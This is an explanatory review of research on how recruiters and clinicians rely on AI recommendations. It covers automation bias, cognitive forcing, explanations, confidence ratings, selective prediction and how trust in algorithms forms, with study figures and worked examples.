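More accurate software could lead to worse decisions if people check only when they think an error is likely. Dell'Acqua makes this argument with a formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In the model, a recruiter gains 1 from a correct decision. If he makes an effort, he always decides correctly, but the effort lowers his gain by C, to 1 − C. If he makes no effort, he follows the software and is right as often as it is. He therefore makes the effort only when the software's chance of error is greater than C.

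Suppose the recruiter minds the effort as much as a 0.2 chance of error. If the software is right 75% of the time, following it carries a 0.25 chance of error, so he makes the effort and always decides correctly. If the software is right 85% of the time, the chance of error falls to 0.15, so he follows it. The better software makes him less accurate but better off, because 0.85 is more than the 0.80 that remains when 0.2 is subtracted for the effort of always being right. In the full model, the software is more certain about some applicants than others, and the accuracy of the final decisions first falls and then rises as the software improves.

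Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform. They received their usual hourly rates, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematical skills, so he could check the recruiters' decisions against correct answers, which hiring experiments usually lack.

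Each recruiter worked with no AI, with software that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or with perfect recommendations. Those with software knew roughly how accurate it was. All practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without it. The figures below combine Dell'Acqua's estimated effects with the averages of the group without AI, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

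| | Followed the software | Correct decisions | Accuracy including confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The clearest result, in the last column, is that recruiters with the 75% software spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% software. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. They didn't open significantly more of the applicant's information, however, so the extra time may have gone into thinking about what they had already seen.

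The evidence that better software led to worse decisions is much weaker. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference is larger on the ten-point scale, which also rewards confidence in a correct decision and penalises it in a wrong one, but its statistical significance is borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would recur if the experiment were repeated, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. The 85% software was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the 75% software as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Either the wording or the number could have changed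 how hard the recruiters worked.

Popular accounts have overstated the results. The table shows that recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, but a passage Collins quotes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* claims they made worse ones.

Recruiters whose software was 85% accurate would have made more correct decisions by following it every time. They overruled about 26 recommendations in every 100, and the figures in the table imply that about 18 of those were right. They accepted only about 7 wrong ones. Underreliance therefore caused more of this supposedly inattentive group's errors than overreliance did. Even the recruiters with perfect recommendations, who had read that these were almost always correct, overruled 15% of them.

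The experiment also undermines the model's assumption that effort always produces the right answer, since the recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua makes this assumption for simplicity, and notes that the same tension would arise if effort only improved accuracy. But when people's own judgement is less accurate than the software's, more effort may lead them to overrule the software more often. Dell'Acqua found signs of this among the more experienced recruiters, who tended to think for themselves. They did better than their less experienced colleagues with software that was right 75% of the time, but worse when the recommendations were perfect.

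### Making people think before they accept

Asking for a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing. Medicine had others before AI, including checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", a deliberate pause before settling on a diagnosis. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested whether similar steps would reduce overreliance on AI. Their 199 participants, recruited through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

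Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw the suggestion immediately followed it to the wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who used a forcing design. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

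Forcing only partly solved the problem. When the AI was wrong about a meal, participants with forcing chose the correct ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion at once and 49% for those with no AI. Over all the meals, forcing made no difference, with 57% correct against 56%. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Participants who thought harder seem to have rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones.

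Whether forcing works may depend on need for cognition, a stable tendency to seek and enjoy effortful thinking. In the weighing described above, effort counts less against checking for a person who enjoys working things out. Buçinca and colleagues measured the trait with four questions and compared people with high and low scores. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people with high need for cognition. Among those with low need for cognition, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

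Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing benefits people with high need for cognition more. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler measure of choosing the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The idea is plausible, but one experiment with such small percentages is weak evidence for choosing different designs for different clinicians or recruiters.

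People may also resent the extra work. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose software based on staff preference might therefore choose the version that protects patients least. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which compares forcing designs for writing with AI, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

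Later research with physicians does not clearly support forcing. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who had to give their own answer first scored no higher than those who saw the AI's answer first. Gaube and colleagues suggested that giving advice only on request might reduce overreliance, but the physicians in the Qazi trial could choose whether to consult the AI and still did worse when it was wrong. That trial had no group that received the advice automatically, so the choice may have helped a little. Qazi and colleagues have since tested a behavioural nudge with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

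All these designs make a person spend time on a case, but they don't make the AI's answer easier to verify. A radiologist who waits 30 seconds for the AI's mark can use the time to look at the scan, but a recruiter who waits 30 seconds for a rating still has no way of knowing how the applicant would perform.

### Whether experts are less susceptible

Crowd workers have little reason to check recommendations. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, they earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and a $3 bonus went only to the best performer in each batch. Nobody ate the meals in the task, so a wrong answer had no effect on a diner. If much of the evidence for automation bias comes from such workers, it may not apply well to clinicians treating patients.

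Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies of AI that explains its recommendations, and they suggest that much of the automation bias in these studies arose because participants had little incentive to review the AI's advice. They count nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and two gave people with relevant expertise a task that didn't match their work. The evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks, as they did in all four studies that found no automation bias.

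Experts can also check a recommendation more easily than crowd workers can. A dermatologist can often judge one by looking at the lesion, while a lay person may have no way to judge it. This could help explain why the 223 dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues relied little on AI, whereas participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. The two studies used different tasks, so expertise is only one possible reason for the difference.

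*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* compared people with different levels of experience on one task, diagnosing middle-ear infections. Its index of automation bias, where values above 1 mean the AI misled people, fell from 1.4 among medical students to 0.9 among physicians with at least 11 years of experience.

In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, experience gave only partial protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.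 These radiologists were working in their own field, as were those in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, who accepted about half of the wrong suggestions.

The objection is therefore partly right. Studies of crowd workers probably exaggerate the effect, and expertise in the task reduces it, but doctors make these errors too. Doctors also have less at stake in an experiment than at work. Gaube and colleagues' participants were expected to spend 10 to 15 minutes reviewing eight cases online in return for a place in a raffle, and no patient depended on their answers. Real responsibility ought to make clinicians more careful. Better pay for accuracy might do the same for recruiters, although *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites evidence that the effect of financial rewards on effort depends on how interesting people find the work.

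Other differences between experiments and ordinary work, however, suggest that clinicians may accept wrong recommendations more often at work. Researchers need enough wrong recommendations to study, so the AI was wrong in 25% of cases in the study by Gaube and colleagues, 30% of the later mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and 50% of cases for half of the physicians in the Qazi trial. A hospital would be unlikely to keep software that failed so often. If the software were wrong in 2% of cases and a full list of patients were waiting, a clinician would have less reason to expect a mistake and less time to look for one than the participants in these experiments had.

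## What explanations and confidence ratings do to reliance

Explanations and confidence ratings, unlike cognitive forcing, are supposed to give people a new way to tell whether the AI is wrong. Image software may lay a heatmap over a scan, with the strongest colours marking the regions that most affected its answer. Hiring software can shade the words in a resume in the same way, or draw a bar for each job requirement to show how far the applicant meets it. A language model can write out its reasons. Any of these systems can also show a confidence rating as a percentage or a colour.

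Explanations and confidence ratings affect different parts of the decision to check an AI recommendation. An explanation can make checking easier or more likely to expose a mistake. People can use confidence ratings to identify the recommendations most likely to contain mistakes.

### Easier to check, or only more convincing

Suppose software suggests pneumonia on a chest X-ray and colours the region it based its answer on. If that region is a pacemaker, the physician can see at once that something has gone wrong. But if it is a hazy patch that could be pneumonia or fluid, the colour shows her where the evidence came from, not whether the software interpreted it correctly. She may still find the answer more convincing, because showing the evidence makes the software seem competent, and so accept more of its advice, whether it is right or wrong.

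This can raise her accuracy without making her any better at recognising mistakes. In the invented example of 100 scans, the radiologist got 75 right with relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both at 50%. Suppose an explanation makes her follow the AI in 70% of their disagreements, whichever of them is right. Her score becomes

56 + 0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 14 = 77

She gains two scans because the AI was right in more of the disagreements than she was. If she had been right in 24 of them and the AI in 14, the same explanation would have lowered her score from 75 to 73. An explanation that helped her tell good advice from bad, so that she accepted 70% of the AI's correct advice and rejected 70% of its wrong advice in these disagreements, would have raised her score to about 83. A study that reports only overall accuracy can't distinguish a modest improvement in telling good advice from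 bad from an increased tendency to accept any advice.

### Highlighted words and coloured bars in resumes

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments on explanations in hiring, with 1,403 participants. Participants played recruiters looking for a head of quality management at a car company. Each compared 16 two-page resumes with a list of criteria and judged every applicant suitable or unsuitable. The researchers had written half the resumes to meet the criteria and half to fall short, so each decision had a right answer. After two practice resumes with feedback, some participants worked without advice, while the others saw the result of a supposed prescreening, which was right for 75% of the resumes.

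In the first two experiments, some participants read that the advice came from a colleague who had recently joined the company, and others that it came from a program called AI-Hire. They had up to 45 seconds per resume. The 370 students in Experiment 1a were right 70.4% of the time with the colleague's advice and 67.4% with the software's, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for traits such as attitude toward AI and work experience. Among the 242 human resources employees in Experiment 1b, the figures were 67.0% and 68.1%, and the source had no significant effect.

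Whether the advice was right mattered far more than where it came from. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Experiment | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice | AI advice, no explanation | AI advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (students) | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% | 67.4% | – |
| 1b (employees) | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% | 68.1% | – |
| 2a (heatmap, 60 seconds) | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
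| 2b (heatmap, no time limit) | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| 2c (bars) | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

In Experiment 1a, correct advice raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points and incorrect advice lowered it by 10.6. For an average participant, the 12 correct recommendations added about half a correct decision and the four incorrect ones took away about 0.4, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

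Cecil and colleagues describe the response to wrong advice as overreliance. Participants in Experiment 1a followed wrong advice about 42% of the time, but people without advice got 32% of the resumes wrong, so the advice accounts for only about a quarter of those errors. Participants also rejected 27% of the correct recommendations, which produced about twice as many wrong decisions in total as following wrong ones did. Still, they had trouble recognising bad advice. Those who followed a wrong recommendation rated its quality about as highly as those who followed a correct one.

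The other three experiments, all with students, tested whether explanations would help. In 2a and 2b, AI-Hire showed a heatmap of the resume, with darker shading on words that had influenced its verdict more. Participants in 2a had 60 seconds per resume. The researchers removed the limit in 2b because many participants had still felt rushed and some had found the heatmaps overwhelming. In 2c, a bar for each criterion replaced the heatmap.

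Explained advice led to slightly more correct decisions than unexplained advice in all three experiments, by 0.7, 0.8 and 1.7 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In experiment 2a, participants with heatmaps did significantly better than those with no advice, but participants with unexplained advice did almost as well as those with heatmaps. Comparing only the heatmap and no-advice groups would therefore wrongly attribute the improvement to the heatmaps. When the advice was wrong, heatmaps seemed to help participants resist it in 2a but to make them more likely to follow it in 2b, and both results could be due to chance.

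The bars in 2c should have been easier to use. A bar was green if the applicant fully met the criterion and red otherwise, and an applicant was suitable only if every bar was green. If the software rejected someone whose bars were all green, the verdict was plainly wrong. But the bars reveal an error only when the verdict contradicts them. If the software misreads a resume and colours a bar wrongly, the recruiter has to find the relevant line in the resume to notice, which he would have had to do without the bars.

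When the advice was wrong, participants who saw the bars were more confident in their decisions than those who didn't, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The bars made almost no difference to confidence when the advice was right. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the bars made bad advice easier to spot, so participants felt surer about overruling it. But the bars didn't significantly improve accuracy when the advice was wrong, so some participants may just have been more confident in the same mistakes.

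The participants' answers had no real consequences, and most participants had little or no hiring experience. The strict criteria also made these verdicts easier to explain than most real ones. A recruiter can check a bar for a required certificate in seconds, but would have almost nothing to check if the bar were for leadership potential.

### Why clinical studies disagree

Studies with clinicians have had mixed results too. Jackson and colleagues found 13 that tested whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. The reviewers counted as an explanation anything meant to explain, support or clarify the AI's decisions, so the 13 studies tested quite different things.

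One reason for the disagreement is that the effect depends on whether the AI is right. In two studies, explanations made clinicians accept more correct advice, which improved their performance. In three, explanations made them accept more wrong advice. Two of those three are also among the five that found an overall improvement. As with the radiologist who gained two scans, accuracy rose overall even though the explanations did harm when the AI was wrong. But in two other studies, explanations worked as intended, and clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice.

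Explanations gave clinicians little if any protection against deliberately biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a study led by Sarah Jabbour. Explanations should be most useful when a model is systematically wrong, because they should repeatedly show its reliance on the wrong evidence. According to AuntMinnieEurope, however, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% with the biased predictions alone and to 63.9% when explanations were added, a difference that was not statistically significant.

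Expertise also matters, because a person needs some knowledge to judge an explanation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found a benefit for physicians who were not specialists in the task, but the finding is limited to correct advice. A good explanation may persuade a physician who seldom reads X-rays to accept a correct answer, and she will do better as a result, but she may be no better at recognizing a wrong answer when it is explained well.

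Specialists are in a better position to do that. In one study in the review by Jackson and colleagues, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's recommendation came with low certainty. But in another, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. With one study on each side, the review doesn't show whether experts or non-experts gain more from explanations.

The type of explanation may also matter. Some explanations describe how a model works and how well it performs in general, while others give reasons for its answer about a particular patient. In the two studies that compared these types, reasons about the patient led to better performance in one and more agreement with the AI in the other. Two more studies compared different ways of giving reasons about the patient and found no difference in performance.

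A later experiment did find that accuracy differed with the type of explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with images. One group worked alone. The others had output from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy with the step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI, 7.2 points higher than with the bare diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than with the list.

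Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. That is plausible, because a radiologist can compare each step with the image and the patient's history. But the AI's advice was also more accurate in this group. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it had to reason step by step, against 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. That difference could raise radiologists' accuracy by up to five points if they all followed the advice, so part of the 7.2-point gain may have come from better diagnoses rather than better explanations. The gain over the diagnosis alone was also not statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as experience (P = 0.081).

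Physicians did not do significantly better with the list of five diagnoses than they did alone, even though the list resembles the way they already work through difficult cases. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade summary of the experiment, reports that the list also increased the risk of following wrong suggestions. The first diagnosis on the list was right in only 65% of cases, and wrong diagnoses came with written justifications just as right ones did.

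### When the system withholds its advice

If people can't reliably recognise bad advice, a hospital or employer could try not to show it to them. Cecil and colleagues suggest displaying advice only when the system is certain enough, an approach computer scientists call selective prediction. The system estimates how likely its answer is to be right and shows it only if the estimate passes a threshold. Otherwise, the person decides without it. With a threshold of 80%, a physician would see a diagnosis rated 90% likely to be correct but not one rated 65%. A higher threshold hides more wrong answers but also more right ones.

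Developers have mostly evaluated selective prediction by simulation, combining separate records of people's decisions and the AI's. These simulations assume that people who know the AI has withheld its answer will decide exactly as they would without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states.

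Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none of them. Each condition had its own treatment (antibiotics, diuretics or steroids), so every case required three decisions. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, an AI model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100, and in three of those six at least one score was potentially misleading. One group saw every score, while the other saw a message in place of each potentially misleading score, saying that the model deferred to the clinician.

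The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. They hid every wrong score. They also hid a few correct ones, about 11% of all hidden scores, because no real system would identify its own mistakes perfectly. A hospital's software would have to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it would show some wrong answers that it had rated with high confidence. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians react to missing advice when the filter is unusually good.

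The results below cover only the conditions for which the researchers' filter had marked the AI's score as potentially harmful.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient didn't have | Left a condition untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI showed its score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI withheld its score | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the misleading scores led to fewer errors overall than showing them. Nearly all of the improvement came from a drop in unnecessary treatments, which returned to the level without AI. Clinicians still missed as many conditions as those who saw the scores, and significantly more than they had missed without AI.

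Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Seeing scores for other conditions may also have made those conditions come to mind more easily. If the software rates heart failure as likely and gives no score for pneumonia, a physician may prescribe diuretics, feel that she has explained the patient's breathlessness, and never order antibiotics. A recruiter might similarly take a blank in a column of ratings for a low rating.

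Experience with decision support may help clinicians avoid missing conditions when the AI withholds its score. Clinicians who had never used decision support missed conditions at a rate 13 percentage points higher when the AI withheld its score than when they had no AI. For those who had used it, the rate was only 2 points higher. This difference between the groups was not tested for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, as opposed to nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

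The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected results on the later ones. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two AI groups, but the main statistical tests compared each group with the cases without AI, so the improvement from 50% to 55% is less certain. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the illness. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating acute respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

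### Showing how confident the system is

A confidence rating appears alongside the AI's recommendation and is meant to show people how much to doubt it. This works only if the ratings are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers rated 90% likely to be correct are correct.

Good confidence ratings could make checking worthwhile even when software is seldom wrong. The recruiter in the earlier example used software that was wrong 5% of the time, and he skipped the four-minute close reading that would have exposed half of its mistakes. Suppose the same software reports high confidence for 80% of applicants and is wrong about 2% of them, and reports low confidence for the other 20% and is wrong about 17% of them. Its overall error rate is still 5%. A close reading now saves about ten minutes on average when confidence is low and just over one minute when it is high. If he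 reads only the 20 low-confidence cases in every 100, he will find 1.7 of the five mistakes, compared with 2.5 if he had read all 100.

The drawback of relying on confidence ratings is that the user will no longer look for mistakes in the recommendations rated as confident. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI expressed high certainty. The reviewers see this as a possible sign of automation bias.

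In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues combined a general accuracy figure with a rating for each case. Their 72 physicians, all trained in AI, judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Unlike in their earlier trial, both groups received the flawed advice, and only one group got help in spotting it.

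When physicians in that group opened a recommendation, they saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a confidence rating for that recommendation, shown as a number and a colour. Qazi and colleagues calculated the rating by asking three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) how confident they were in the recommendation and averaging their answers. The rating was red if the average was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if all three models were 100% confident. If the test accuracy were 85%, an average of 75% would be red and an average of 95% would be orange. The warning that AI can make mistakes stayed on the screen even when the rating was green.

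Reviewers who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain would be useful if confirmed, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much in practice. Qazi and colleagues posted the results as a preprint in June 2026.

Physicians saw the accuracy figure and the coloured rating together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The score also covers all of a physician's reasoning, including the alternatives considered and the next steps, so it doesn't measure how many wrong recommendations were rejected or whether a red light put anyone off a correct one. The risk of physicians being put off correct recommendations would grow in ordinary use. The AI was wrong in half of the trial's cases, so a warning was likely to be justified.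 If it were wrong in 2% of cases, even a fairly accurate warning system would raise mostly false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore it.

The errors in the trial may also have been unusually easy for the rating models to catch, because the researchers had written them into the advice. Language models are trained on much of the same material, so they may well make some of the same mistakes. If all three rating models make the same mistake as the model that gave the advice, they will rate its wrong answer highly, and the physician will see orange or green.

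## How trust in a system forms and changes

A physician who sees a green rating beside a system's recommendation already has an opinion of that system, which she began to form before she first used it. People differ in how readily they trust technology, which psychologists measure by asking how much they agree with statements such as "Technology is reliable." This readiness and what she has heard about the product shape her first impression. She then revises her trust as she sees some of the system's recommendations turn out right or wrong. Her trust affects how often she follows the system, and what she follows partly determines what she learns about it next.

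### Evidence, familiarity and the first mistakes

A physician may trust a system because of evidence that it performs well, such as a clinical trial or a record of correct answers in her own hospital. She may also trust it out of feeling or familiarity, because it writes fluently, a respected colleague likes it, or she has used it for a year without noticing any trouble. A year of use is evidence of performance only if she learned which recommendations were right.

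Clinicians say their trust in a system depends on more than evidence that it works. Tun, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, reviewed 27 studies and sorted the influences on trust into eight themes. These include reliability and validation, as well as familiarity, ease of use and control over the tool. In one study, ten primary care clinicians wanted to know whether randomised trials had validated a system and whether other clinicians used it. Most of the 27 studies relied on interviews or focus groups, so the themes show what clinicians think matters to them, but not how much each theme changes what they do.

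The two grounds are hard to separate in daily work. In *Redefining intelligence*, a researcher watched a Dutch dermatologist look at a photo of a mole he considered harmless and point to the software's low risk score as confirmation. Unless someone removes the mole and examines it, the dermatologist can judge the score only against his own opinion, and each agreement can make him surer of both the software and himself.

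*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* tracked trust over 21 successive cases. The 68 participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale, and then learned whether it was right. The first four recommendations were right and the next two wrong. In the group that saw one series of cases, average trust rose from 5.0 to 5.4 over the first four, fell to 3.6 at the fifth and ended at 3.2. In the group that saw the other series, it started at 4.8, fell to 3.5 at the fifth case and recovered to 4.3 by the end. Participants rated each recommendation before learning whether it was right, so trust fell at the fifth case because the advice looked wrong to them.

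Trust in one recommendation also seemed to carry over to the next. Each extra point of trust in one was associated with about 0.27 points more in the next, although this may be partly because some people give higher ratings than others. Participants' behaviour also diverged from their trust. By the 17th case, they had seen at least seven wrong recommendations, but 53 of the 68 still accepted the correct recommendation in that case.

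### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Statistical formulas usually predict better than people, but people often refuse to use them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite a pooled analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms were about 10% more accurate on average. They suspected that people turn against an algorithm when they see it make mistakes, and tested this in five experiments.

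In the first experiment, 361 people, mostly in their early twenties, played admissions officers at a business school. They predicted how real former students had ranked among their classmates, using information such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results. Another group made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

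Across the experiments, people who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who is not bothered by a bad choice of route but stops trusting a satnav that makes the same mistake. People seem to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same error.

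Some loss of trust after a mistake is sensible, but a few early mistakes are weak evidence. If a system is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, about 26% of new users will see at least two mistakes in their first five cases, even though the system may be more accurate than they are. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same researchers, reports that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify the output even slightly, which suggests that a wish for control is also involved.

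### Giving an algorithm more weight than a person

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference, with people relying more on advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the number came from an algorithm and the others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm had averaged those guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way toward the advice with the algorithm label and 30% with the human one. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds would thus have moved to 174 with the algorithm label and 177 with the human one. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so moving further would have made either guess more accurate.

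The preference for algorithmic advice also appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs and predicted how attractive one person would find another. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict one of these results, and those researchers expected people to be averse to the algorithm's advice.

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain the contrast.

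| | Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | Logg and colleagues, first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict students' success | Estimate a weight from a photo |
| Algorithm's mistakes | Visible to two of the four groups | Not visible |
| Alternative to the algorithm | The participant's own predictions | The same number from other people |
| Measure | Choice of one source for ten predictions | Weight of advice |

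Seeing an algorithm make mistakes explains much of why people lose trust in it. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the aversion experiments chose the model more often than a human forecaster when they had not seen the model's errors. People may well start out favourable to an algorithm and turn against it later, so findings of preference for algorithms and aversion to them are compatible. But errors don't always reduce trust. Logg and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it make mistakes.

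Whether people prefer an algorithm also depends on what they compare it with. People give advice from anyone less weight than it deserves, so someone who rejects an algorithm in favour of her own estimate may distrust the algorithm or just be very sure of herself. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Clinicians and recruiters usually face the same choice, because they compare the software's recommendation with their own judgement and rarely with another adviser's.

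Expertise also reduces reliance on algorithmic advice. National security professionals who make forecasts as part of their work gave such advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Trust also seems to depend on the type of task. People prefer their friends' suggestions to a computer's for books, films and jokes, where there is no right answer. In another study that Logg and colleagues discuss, people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. That result is harder to interpret because doctors are experts, so participants may have had good reason to think the doctor's advice was better. If the type of task does matter, a recruiter might accept software's count of an applicant's years of experience but ignore its rating of her personality.

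Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* cites another proposal, that people prefer algorithms when deciding for others and human judgment when deciding for themselves. Clinicians and recruiters decide for others, so the proposal would predict appreciation in both settings. But the admissions task also involved other people, and it produced aversion.

Averages hide large differences between individuals. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when they choose between a human and an algorithm across various settings. Many come to prefer the algorithm when they learn something about it, but many others don't change their minds. Among professionals, labeling advice as human or algorithmic may by itself matter little. The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, or to the decisions of the human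 resources employees who got resume advice from either a colleague or a program.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

The study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues shows how firmly experts can keep to their own judgement. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and after each rating saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and the researchers had made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

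The dermatologists corrected 139 of the 1,384 answers they had gotten wrong when the AI was right, a relative AI reliance of 10.0%. They kept 487 of the 569 answers they had gotten right when the AI was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 85.6%. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, from 64% to 65%, but would have reached 79% if they had followed the AI every time. The 1,245 mistakes they could have corrected by following the AI far outnumbered the 82 correct answers they gave up when it was wrong.

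The scoring makes the dermatologists look somewhat more stubborn than they were. An answer for a malignant lesion counted as correct only above 60, so a dermatologist who started at 20, saw the AI's answer of 80 and moved halfway, to 50, would still have counted as wrong. Even so, the average weight of advice, meaning the share of the distance to the AI's answer that a dermatologist moved, was only about 0.1, far below the 0.30 to 0.35 that Logg and colleagues give as typical.

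Medical experience and readiness to trust technology both predicted reliance, but the effects were small. Through its effect on trust in this AI, each extra point of readiness on a five-point scale was associated with relative AI reliance about 2.5 percentage points higher and relative self-reliance 3 points lower. People who trusted technology more were therefore more likely to accept the AI's advice both when it corrected them and when it misled them. Thirty more years in dermatology, also through trust, was associated with relative AI reliance roughly 3 points lower and relative self-reliance roughly 3 points higher.

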